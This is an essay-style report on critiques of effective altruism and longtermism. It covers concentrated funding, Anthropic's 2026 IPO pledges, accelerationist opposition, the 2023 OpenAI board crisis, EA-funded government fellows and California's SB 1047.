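Eleven months before FTX failed, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warned in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk depended on too few people and too few donors. They were criticising their own field, since Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that a small, like-minded group had settled what counts as a catastrophe for humanity and what counts as a good future, and that governments were starting to listen to that group. In their view, planning for the whole species on the basis of views few people hold is dangerous, whether or not those views are right.

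### How a definition decides what to fear

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise the sum of well-being. Its founding texts are by Bostrom, who counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is a state in which a civilisation has about as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. By that definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without much new technology, just as it would if it died out in a nuclear war.

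Cremer and Kemp thought very few people would accept this. They cited a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism, and a 2007 poll of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. This evidence is thin, because philosophers don't represent the public and members of a transhumanist club don't represent the researchers who study extinction. Cremer and Kemp admitted that nobody had properly surveyed what the world's population wants from the far future.

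They also showed how far Bostrom's definitions had spread. By May 2021, other writers had cited his two main papers on existential risk 1,046 times, compared with 24 times for one of the few papers that offered a different framework. Part of the gap is due to the rival paper coming out in 2018, while Bostrom's came out in 2002 and 2013.

Toby Ord tried to avoid imposing his own values by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He left the question of what that potential is to a "Long Reflection", a patient worldwide discussion to be held once the worst dangers were past. Cremer and Kemp objected that people cannot identify threats to their potential before deciding what it is. They conceded that extinction is an exception, since almost everyone would want to avoid it, and therefore proposed studying extinction risk separately from the question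 of which futures are good.

Bostrom's definition matters for policy because someone who thinks a permanent halt to technology would be a catastrophe has a reason to look for safe ways to build dangerous machines instead of ways to stop them. Ord ranked AI as the largest risk of the century but recommended research on aligned AI over a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that the same field was willing to ban risky experiments on viruses, which play no part in the promised utopia. This criticism is weaker now, because by 2023 many people who worried about extinction were calling for a pause in AI development and evidently did not feel bound by the definition.

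Cremer and Kemp also feared what governments might do with warnings of extinction. Bostrom had discussed a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the police can stop anyone who is about to build a doomsday weapon. He presented this as a possible answer to a hypothetical technology, but in a policy journal and with a box of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp replied that states tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency. They gave the example of nuclear weapons, which led the United States to give the president sole power to launch them.

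### Asking everyone else

They proposed a democratic remedy in which researchers would state their moral assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people with different values. Because ordinary citizens would bear the risk, they would then deliberate in assemblies on any policy the field recommended.

The authors gave three reasons. First, the future of the species belongs to everyone. Second, groups that think in varied ways often solve problems better than uniform groups of experts. Third, voters are unlikely to approve a plan that would kill many of them, so asking them would block the kind of atrocity that Torres imagined.

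Their own history counts against the third reason. The United States was a democracy when it gave its president sole control of the nuclear arsenal, and its voters have never taken that control away. An advisory assembly would not have stopped this. The proposal works better as a check on researchers, because they would have to persuade people who do not already agree with them before calling a policy necessary for human survival.

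### What happened to the critics

When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, they said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. It was the 28th version, and more than twenty people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. The pair said some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending donors, and had warned them in private that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. They said other effective altruists had thanked them but asked not to be named.

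MacAskill replied under Cremer and Kemp's post that it pained him to hear this, and he offered to find money for anyone who wanted to write serious criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. But they had asked the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and give members some control over grants. Under MacAskill's offer, he and his colleagues would still decide which critics to support.

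This is one side's account, and it names none of the people it accuses. The critics said they did not know whether the fear of losing grants was justified, and they described no case in which a funder had punished a critic. But people may keep quiet about a donor who has never threatened anyone, especially when there is no other donor to go to. In 2023 a group of effective altruists published a long list of proposed reforms anonymously.

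*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) appeared in print as a chapter in an anthology on global risk. In the chapter's highlights, Cremer and Kemp added that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

### Few donors, similar members

Critics have good evidence that a few people pay for most of the field. Cremer and Kemp traced the Future of Life Institute to a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, and Kemp's own centre to Jaan Tallinn. They found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for risks from AI (not all of it about extinction), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophes. That money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By the summer of 2022 effective altruism had about $26.6 billion behind it, including Bankman-Fried's fortune of $12.8 billion. After he lost it, the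 movement depended even more on Moskovitz and Tuna.

The movement's members are also demographically similar. In Rethink Priorities' surveys since 2020, roughly seven in ten respondents have been men, about three-quarters have been white, and most have been young graduates. Cremer and Kemp define an elite as a group that has the power to make decisions and that random selection would be unlikely to produce. The movement's membership is plainly not what random selection would produce, but most members have no say over any grant, so only the few who allocate the money have that power. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that charges of white Western saviourism were growing as the movement became richer.

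The best-known symbol of that wealth is Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, then the parent body of the movement's main organisations, bought it as a conference centre with a grant from Open Philanthropy. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls it a castle bought secretly for $18.5 million in the hope of recruiting another Bankman-Fried. The price is about right, but the other claims are less reliable. A New Yorker profile of MacAskill mentioned the purchase in August 2022, months before Torres publicised it, though many members first heard of it from Torres. The line about recruiting the next Bankman-Fried was the journalist's summary, and it referred to spending "thousands of dollars".

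The buyers argued that owning a venue would be cheaper in the long run than hiring hotels, and that they could always sell the house. Effective Ventures put it on the market in 2024 and later sold it, recovering at least part of the money. This defence addresses value for money but not the complaint about power, which is that a handful of people made the decision and most members learned of it from a critic on Twitter.

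Effective altruist organizations changed how they were run after FTX. Effective Ventures went ahead with the break-up it had announced in 2023, and Beckstead and MacAskill left its boards. A small task force collected proposals on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, but had no authority to impose them. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and set up funds that other donors could join. These reforms addressed the failures FTX exposed, mainly weak boards and conflicts of interest. None of them gave outsiders or ordinary members a say over the large grants. Users of the movement's forum do vote each year, but only on how to divide tens of thousands of dollars.

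### Anthropic's shares

The sums became far larger in November 2026, when Anthropic, which the Trump administration was by then attacking for its links to effective altruism, sold shares to the public at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, examined the filing that American companies must make before such a sale and found three ways the company's wealth might reach charity. A Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company, Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one that employees pledge, and the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares.

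| Channel | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | Anthropic has contributed the shares but given no timetable for spending them |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Each employee | Most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | In effect, each employee | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
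| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder | Voluntary and revocable |

The middle two values scale down TechCrunch's estimate, which totaled $156 billion at $95 a share, excluding the founders. That estimate fits the company's filing, since UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for matching, worth $52 billion at $95 each. But the total changes with the share price. Canelakes recalculated it as $144 billion two trading days later, and the next day the share price fell below $83.

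The founders' pledge is just as changeable. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued it at the last private price only a month earlier. The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the founders fulfill their pledges, they will still have about $28 billion between them.

KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company has 5,300 employees, and about half take part in the donation programme. So about 2,650 people could choose where $66 billion goes, and seven people could choose where $112 billion goes. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, which critics already considered too powerful, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. "A wealthy few" is a fair description on these figures.

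It is harder to establish whether they are effective altruists. In a September essay, Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that billions will flow into the movement. Some evidence supports this. KSL reports that Dario Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes do the most good. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions, as summarised by UA.News, suggest that much of the employees' money will go to effective altruist and AI safety groups. But Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that just over 60 current and former employees have signed Giving What We Can's pledge, which is at most about 1% of the present workforce. The true share of sympathisers is higher, because not all of them sign the pledge.

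Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, gets around the difficulty by including staff who are "hiding in plain sight" or merely curious about the movement, a description that could fit almost anyone at the company.

The first gifts do not look like effective altruism. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to a fund for San Francisco-area charities, starting with a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. One of the company's founders will donate to the Trump Accounts savings scheme for children, according to the US treasury secretary.

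### Does the money go round in a circle?

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects instead to where effective altruism's money goes. Its author, Jacob Davis, finds the founding idea of effective giving hard to fault and calls bednets a good place for a donor's money, but he says most of the money now goes elsewhere. Of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, he counts nearly $490 million (58%) for "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) for global health and development.

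Davis took the figures from a database of effective altruist grants, not from Coefficient's own accounts. They cover a single year, which can mislead when a funder makes large commitments that last several years. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, more than six times Davis's figure for a year of global health grants. His figures also show what the grants were for but not who received them, and an AI safety grant can go to a computer scientist with no ties to effective altruism. To show that effective altruists mostly fund one another, Davis would have to count how many of the recipients are effective altruists.

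The best evidence for circular funding is older. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* listed the FTX Future Fund's commitments to the movement's own institutions, including $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. Those two commitments came to about a fifth of the fund's spending. MacAskill advised both the fund and Longview, and he had co-founded the Centre. The money might have been well spent, but outsiders have little reason to trust people so close to an organisation to judge its merits.

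Davis also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, given that Anthropic, a leading AI safety organisation, is worth $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects the profits investors expect from selling Claude, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making such systems safe. His stronger point is that techniques developed for safety have also made the models more capable, so a grant meant to reduce a danger may help to increase it.

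The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) suspects self-deception. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, she thinks a utilitarian can usually persuade himself that what he wants is also best for the world. A rich donor, for example, can justify his luxuries as a way of attracting other rich donors. She also repeats a former employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would give away two-thirds of his equity, and that he could not tell whether the job depended on his answer. If that was common, some pledges are less voluntary than they sound. Stock says the founders promised 80% of their wealth. The filing covers only their shares in Anthropic, though for most of them that is probably nearly the same thing.

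Abraham Rowe, himself an effective altruist, had already made her argument about temptation in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (May 2026). He wrote that the expected money reminded him of the months before FTX collapsed, though he did not suspect fraud. He was leaving his job to start a small charity, and he felt constant pressure from other effective altruists to move to San Francisco instead, earn more and get closer to power. In his view, one of the movement's greatest failures was not grappling with the corrupting effect of power.

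None of these writers makes much of the conflict of interest that I think matters most.

Many organisations that scrutinise AI companies already rely on effective altruist donors, and Anthropic's staff may soon be among the largest. How much those staff can give depends on Anthropic's share price. The value of the Public Benefit Fund also depends on it, and Anthropic's board may increase the fund's stake by another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. An institute that relies on this money could therefore reduce its own future income by publishing evidence of a serious danger in Claude. Moskovitz and Tuna seem to have seen the problem in their own case, since they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally, but the value of those shares still depends on the company's success.

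Donations from thousands of employees would also make the movement less dependent on a single couple, one of the things Cremer and Kemp asked for. But the employees' wealth would all come from one company.

### Spending without a vote

Defenders of effective altruism reply that all philanthropy is undemocratic. Nobody elected Rockefeller or Carnegie, and critics rarely ask for public approval of a millionaire's gift to an opera house. They are right, so the complaint should lead to rules for every large donor, such as a minimum rate of spending. Some of the Anthropic shares will go into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

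The comparison with other charity also fits some gifts better than others. A family can refuse a bednet, and GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, lets recipients choose what to buy. But nobody can opt out of the effects of a national AI policy. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and people who disagree with the group's aims will still live under any law it helps to pass. The group's opponents in the industry also spend heavily, which may justify the gift as a counterweight, but it means that wealthy donors are funding both sides.

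Coefficient's $8 billion has funded work on global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. Singer told the Associated Press that the coming wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to act on extreme poverty. Someone who worries about concentrated power can welcome this giving and still object that the same few people could move the money elsewhere next year.

The most interesting defence is that the beneficiaries have no vote. Hens and people of the next century cannot vote anywhere, and the poor of Malawi cannot vote in American elections. Elected governments neglect all three, so a donor who spends on them corrects a fault in democracy. Cremer and Kemp's assemblies would not represent hens or future people, since every member would be a living human being.

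Future people cannot vote, so they cannot dismiss the donors who claim to represent them. This matters a great deal when donors claim to know that future people would want a settled galaxy or digital minds, because nobody can contradict them. It hardly matters when the aim is to prevent extinction, which almost everyone alive opposes for their own sake.

The charge against effective altruism combines an objection about values with one about power. The first is that the future longtermists want is repellent, and it would be just as strong if the idea had come from someone with no money and a referendum had approved it. The second is that one foundation decides which researchers have jobs, and that its critics are afraid to sign their names. This objection would remain even if every grant bought bednets. Both apply to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, in which a disputed idea of the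 good determines which policies count as protecting humanity.

Cremer saw power as the main problem. She wrote about Bankman-Fried for Vox in January 2023, and *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Griffes, 2023), a forum discussion of her essay, notes that she did not think longtermism or utilitarianism was the main cause of what he did. She had long blamed the movement's structure, which could be changed without anyone changing their mind about population ethics.

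Effective altruists disagree about whether the pursuit of influence has also made the movement enemies. In the comments on Rowe's essay, Rohin Shah argued that the industry's lobbyists must have some reason for attacking effective altruists but not AI ethics researchers. His best guess was the movement's "intense focus on gaining influence and power". Mike Levine replied that the lobbyists would attack anyone in their way and say anything they thought might help them win.

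## Opposition from the technology industry, 2023 to 2025

Venture capitalists and technology executives turned against effective altruism in 2023, when the United States, Britain and the European Union were starting to write rules for AI. Many of these opponents owned shares in companies that the rules would affect. Their investments are on record, but the claim that money explains their opinions is usually a guess, because several of them disliked regulation long before they had anything to gain from AI.

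### Andreessen's list of enemies

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape, runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, he declared that everything good comes from growth (Andreessen, 2023). He thinks only new technology can keep an economy growing for ever, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He wants markets to choose the technology, because knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers and no planner can collect it. As smarter machines find cheaper energy and cheaper energy runs more machines, he predicts, prices will fall until every physical good costs as little as a pencil. He expects this abundance to increase the population to at least 50 billion, with many more people later living on other planets.

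He also offered innovation as an alternative to organised giving. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he wrote that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create and everyone else gets 98%, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic". An entrepreneur who believes this may see little need to donate her own share. But Nordhaus was estimating an average for past inventions, which is not much help in judging a technology that might cause an unprecedented disaster.

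Near the end of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He did not name effective altruism or longtermism. He treated existential risk and tech ethics as parts of the same campaign, although the people concerned with each often distrust each other, as Gebru's criticism shows.

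Andreessen ended with a list of "patron saints". The first was an anonymous Twitter account, @BasedBeffJezos, whose owner had helped to start effective accelerationism (e/acc), a name that parodies effective altruism, in 2022. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the owner was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. According to Lonsdale in the podcast interview *Accelerate or Die!*, Verdon started e/acc as a counterweight to people who wanted less growth or feared AI. Verdon had also founded Extropic, a company developing a new kind of computer, and would profit if demand for computing grew.

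The movement's early theory is stranger than Andreessen's. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff claimed that physics favours civilisations that are better at finding usable energy and putting it to work, and that people should follow this "will of the universe". He had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he would not count it as a loss if machines carried on civilisation without humans. Even if he is right about the physics, that gives nobody a duty to help the process along, and few accelerationists accept the same reasoning about ageing, which is also natural.

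| | Andreessen | Beff | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a good future contains | Billions more people with cheap goods | Ever larger and smarter civilisations, human or not | As much well-being as possible, perhaps including digital minds |
| Who steers towards it | Buyers and sellers | Nobody, since people should speed up a natural process | Societies that keep revising their values |
| Gravest danger | Stagnation | Restrictions that reduce variety | Extinction, or fixing bad values permanently |

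The three men all hope for a much larger civilisation, and they disagree mostly about whether anyone needs to guide its development. Andreessen calls his machine of technology and markets "pro-human" and says it works for us, which Beff never promised.

Andreessen's gravest charge against AI safety was that slowing AI down costs lives, and that deaths which a delayed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 6 million lives, and human extinction would cost 8 billion, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

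6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075,

or about one in 1,300. Future generations do not enter into this sum. Andreessen can reject the delay only because he thinks that the danger is close to zero, and in an essay that June he had written that AI would no more come to life than a toaster would. He and the people he accused of murder were disagreeing about a probability.

Marc Andreessen's firm had invested in AI companies, including OpenAI, so he had a clear financial interest in fast development. He had also been writing in praise of software and building for more than a decade. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists two further influences: scrutiny of the industry after Bankman-Fried's fraud, and President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires. Both are second-hand reports of his thinking.

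VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* reported that the manifesto's list of enemies had shocked Silicon Valley. The objection in the title of Meyer (2023), *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, is hard to answer, since Andreessen had named statism and central planning as enemies while calling his philosophy non-political. Others in the industry liked the message. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the well-known figures who took an interest in e/acc, some of whom added the term to their online names. The article describes effective altruism and AI safety as e/acc's chief adversaries, and observes that e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than about what it wanted. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July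 2024, giving his policies on AI and cryptocurrency among their reasons. On New Year's Day, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their 2023 conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then controlled by a non-profit board whose first duty was to humanity, not to investors. The dismissal gave accelerationists a much better-known case to cite in their arguments.

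The directors lost control within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want him back, besides any loyalty. Altman agreed to return on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats in the settlement.

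Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both lost their seats on OpenAI's board, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left the seat he had taken when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was a trustee of Effective Ventures. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also lost his seat, while Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, kept his. Neither man had comparable links to the movement.

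The board would not explain why it had removed Altman, so investors and journalists offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had been an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The Wall Street Journal's headline that week attributed the crisis to a fervent belief that had split Silicon Valley. This explanation was still appearing in 2025, when Tani (2025) wrote in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that effective altruists who had helped to found OpenAI had tried to oust Altman. Neither Toner nor McCauley was a founder. Sutskever was, but he was not known as an effective altruist.

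Some evidence supported Khosla's reading. After dismissing Altman, the directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined. When executives told Toner that the company might collapse, she reportedly replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her remark sounds utilitarian, but it also follows from OpenAI's charter, which put humanity ahead of shareholders. A director who had never heard of effective altruism could have read the charter the same way.

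Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days during the crisis, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI's new directors then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the lawyers concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not dismissed him over worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him. OpenAI never released the full findings, and the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

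In May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said that, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he had misled other directors to try to push her off the board. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chairman, responded by repeating the lawyers' conclusion.

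Sutskever's account is the most telling because he had no stake in defending effective altruism. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the material had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not known as an effective altruist either.

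Toner's and Sutskever's accounts agree with the review that the directors no longer trusted Altman. Toner mentions safety mainly as one of the subjects on which she says he misled them. Effective altruism may help explain why two directors took that so seriously. It cannot explain why Sutskever wrote the memo or why D'Angelo voted with them, and the majority needed both men's votes.

### Politico and the advisers in Washington

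In the week before Andreessen published his manifesto, Politico reported that donors linked to effective altruism were paying for AI advisers across the American government. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, wrote several more articles, which the LessWrong post *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles* collected. Unlike Andreessen, Bordelon had no stake in AI companies. Some of the critics he relied on wanted more regulation of AI and made a complaint similar to Gebru's.

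Lazzaro (2023) summarised the first report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, prepare AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. A fourth fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies. This was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows non-profits to pay temporary government staff. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

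Lazzaro called this influence covert. The word does not fit the funder's behaviour well, because Open Philanthropy's public website lists the first 15 fellows, where each worked, and the total cost, $2,869,940. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, and five went to government offices, including that of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators who worked with Schumer on AI policy. Still, a voter who wrote to Heinrich about AI would probably not have known to check that website.

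Open Philanthropy had handed the programme over to a new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on, and that he would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policies. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than AI companies pay. One had helped to run the government's free Covid test programme, and others worked on subjects far from extinction risk, such as auditing AI tools for fairness.

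Conservatives took up the story later. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It pointed to their work on export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that mattered to their funders. But the reporters found that some fellows doubted effective altruism and had published essays against its predictions of apocalypse.

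In a September 2024 letter, Senator Ted Cruz demanded that the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, explain its part in Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He relied on a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, especially of the section requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risk. A spokesperson said RAND had made only initial recommendations. Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies and let officials censor speech.

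He got some of the connections wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He also said that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust the previous December. Moskovitz did have a real connection to Anthropic, having invested in it in 2021.

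The critics contradicted one another about what the advisers were doing. Politico's sources expected them to spare the AI companies, while Cruz thought they were burdening AI development to help a few of those companies. Export controls reduced sales for chipmakers such as Nvidia, and Blumenthal's licensing plan would have restricted OpenAI, which his fellow had just left. These policies are hard to reconcile with the idea that the fellows were there to protect their former employers.

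Who paid the fellows and where they worked is documented, but the claim that donors dictated their advice is an inference. Neither Lazzaro nor the Examiner gives an example of a donor telling a fellow what to recommend. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concedes this about Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who helped design the chip controls in Biden's White House, and notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Donors who choose such people don't need to instruct them. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The government also reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so his case differs from that of fellows whose pay came from a foundation.

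Effective altruists were not the first to fund government staff. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. That affair caused a brief controversy and was not linked to any philosophy. Because effective altruism was a named movement, critics could blame it, and each new fellowship looked like more evidence of a plan.

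Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. His party's platform had promised this, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and those objections would have been reason enough to revoke it without Politico's reports. The coverage had a more visible effect on the funder, Open Philanthropy. Tani reported that the coverage had bothered Open Philanthropy, which hired people with experience in political communications and changed its name in 2025.

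Tani's article also describes OpenAI using the same kind of argument against journalists. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that the author's salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places young reporters in newsrooms. Tarbell's funders included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which was mentioned in the story. NBC added a note disclosing the connection. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Tarbell says that its funders have no influence over what fellows write, but readers were entitled to know about the funding from the start.

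### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made California the first American state to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. In its final form it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No released model was then known to have passed both thresholds, though several companies expected to do so soon. Developers of such models would have had to

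- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a version of it
- protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy under their control
- assess whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and not punish employees who raised concerns.

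A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm from a model acting largely by itself. The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules.

Opponents, particularly accelerationists and venture capitalists on social media, presented the bill as an effective altruist project. This had some basis, since one of the bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had taken money from both Open Philanthropy and FTX. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded an AI safety testing company that might have gained business from the rules. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out. The other two sponsors, a progressive economic group and a youth organisation concerned with AI, did not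 come out of effective altruism. Hollywood's actors' union supported the bill, as did Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk.

None of these duties depends on a belief about the far future. Someone who cares only about Californians alive today has reason to want protection from a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, a loss many thousands of times smaller than human extinction. People could learn from the label who had helped write the bill, but it did not help them judge whether the bill was good.

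The more substantial objections concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them, which would hurt universities and small companies. Wiener's amendments limited the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled and raised the threshold at which someone who modified a model became responsible for it. Li had raised money from a16z for her own company, though academics without such backing made the same argument. OpenAI, Meta and Google, which the bill would have regulated, also opposed it. OpenAI said the issue should be left to the federal government. Y Combinator and a16z also circulated a claim that founders could go to prison over the bill, based on an early provision about lying under oath that Wiener later removed.

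Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, and Wiener accepted several of them. He dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by large majorities at the end of August.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, imposing the same strict standards on a large model doing basic tasks as on one making critical decisions with sensitive data. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the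 state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

Newsom's explanation for his veto did not mention effective altruism. His second reason is much closer to the AI ethics argument that a system's safety depends on its use than to anything in Andreessen's manifesto. Many of the bill's supporters suspected that he was protecting an important industry and his chances of running for president. They may have been right, and his remark about the 32 companies shows that he was considering the industry. But his stated objections concerned the bill's design, and the following year he signed a narrower law on the same subject.

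### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The dispute over state AI laws reached the White House in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay calling himself a technology optimist but comparing AI to a mysterious creature that people should fear a little. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, responded on X. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The post did not mention effective altruism. By May 2026 Sacks had left that job, and Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, named him among those who lobbied the president.

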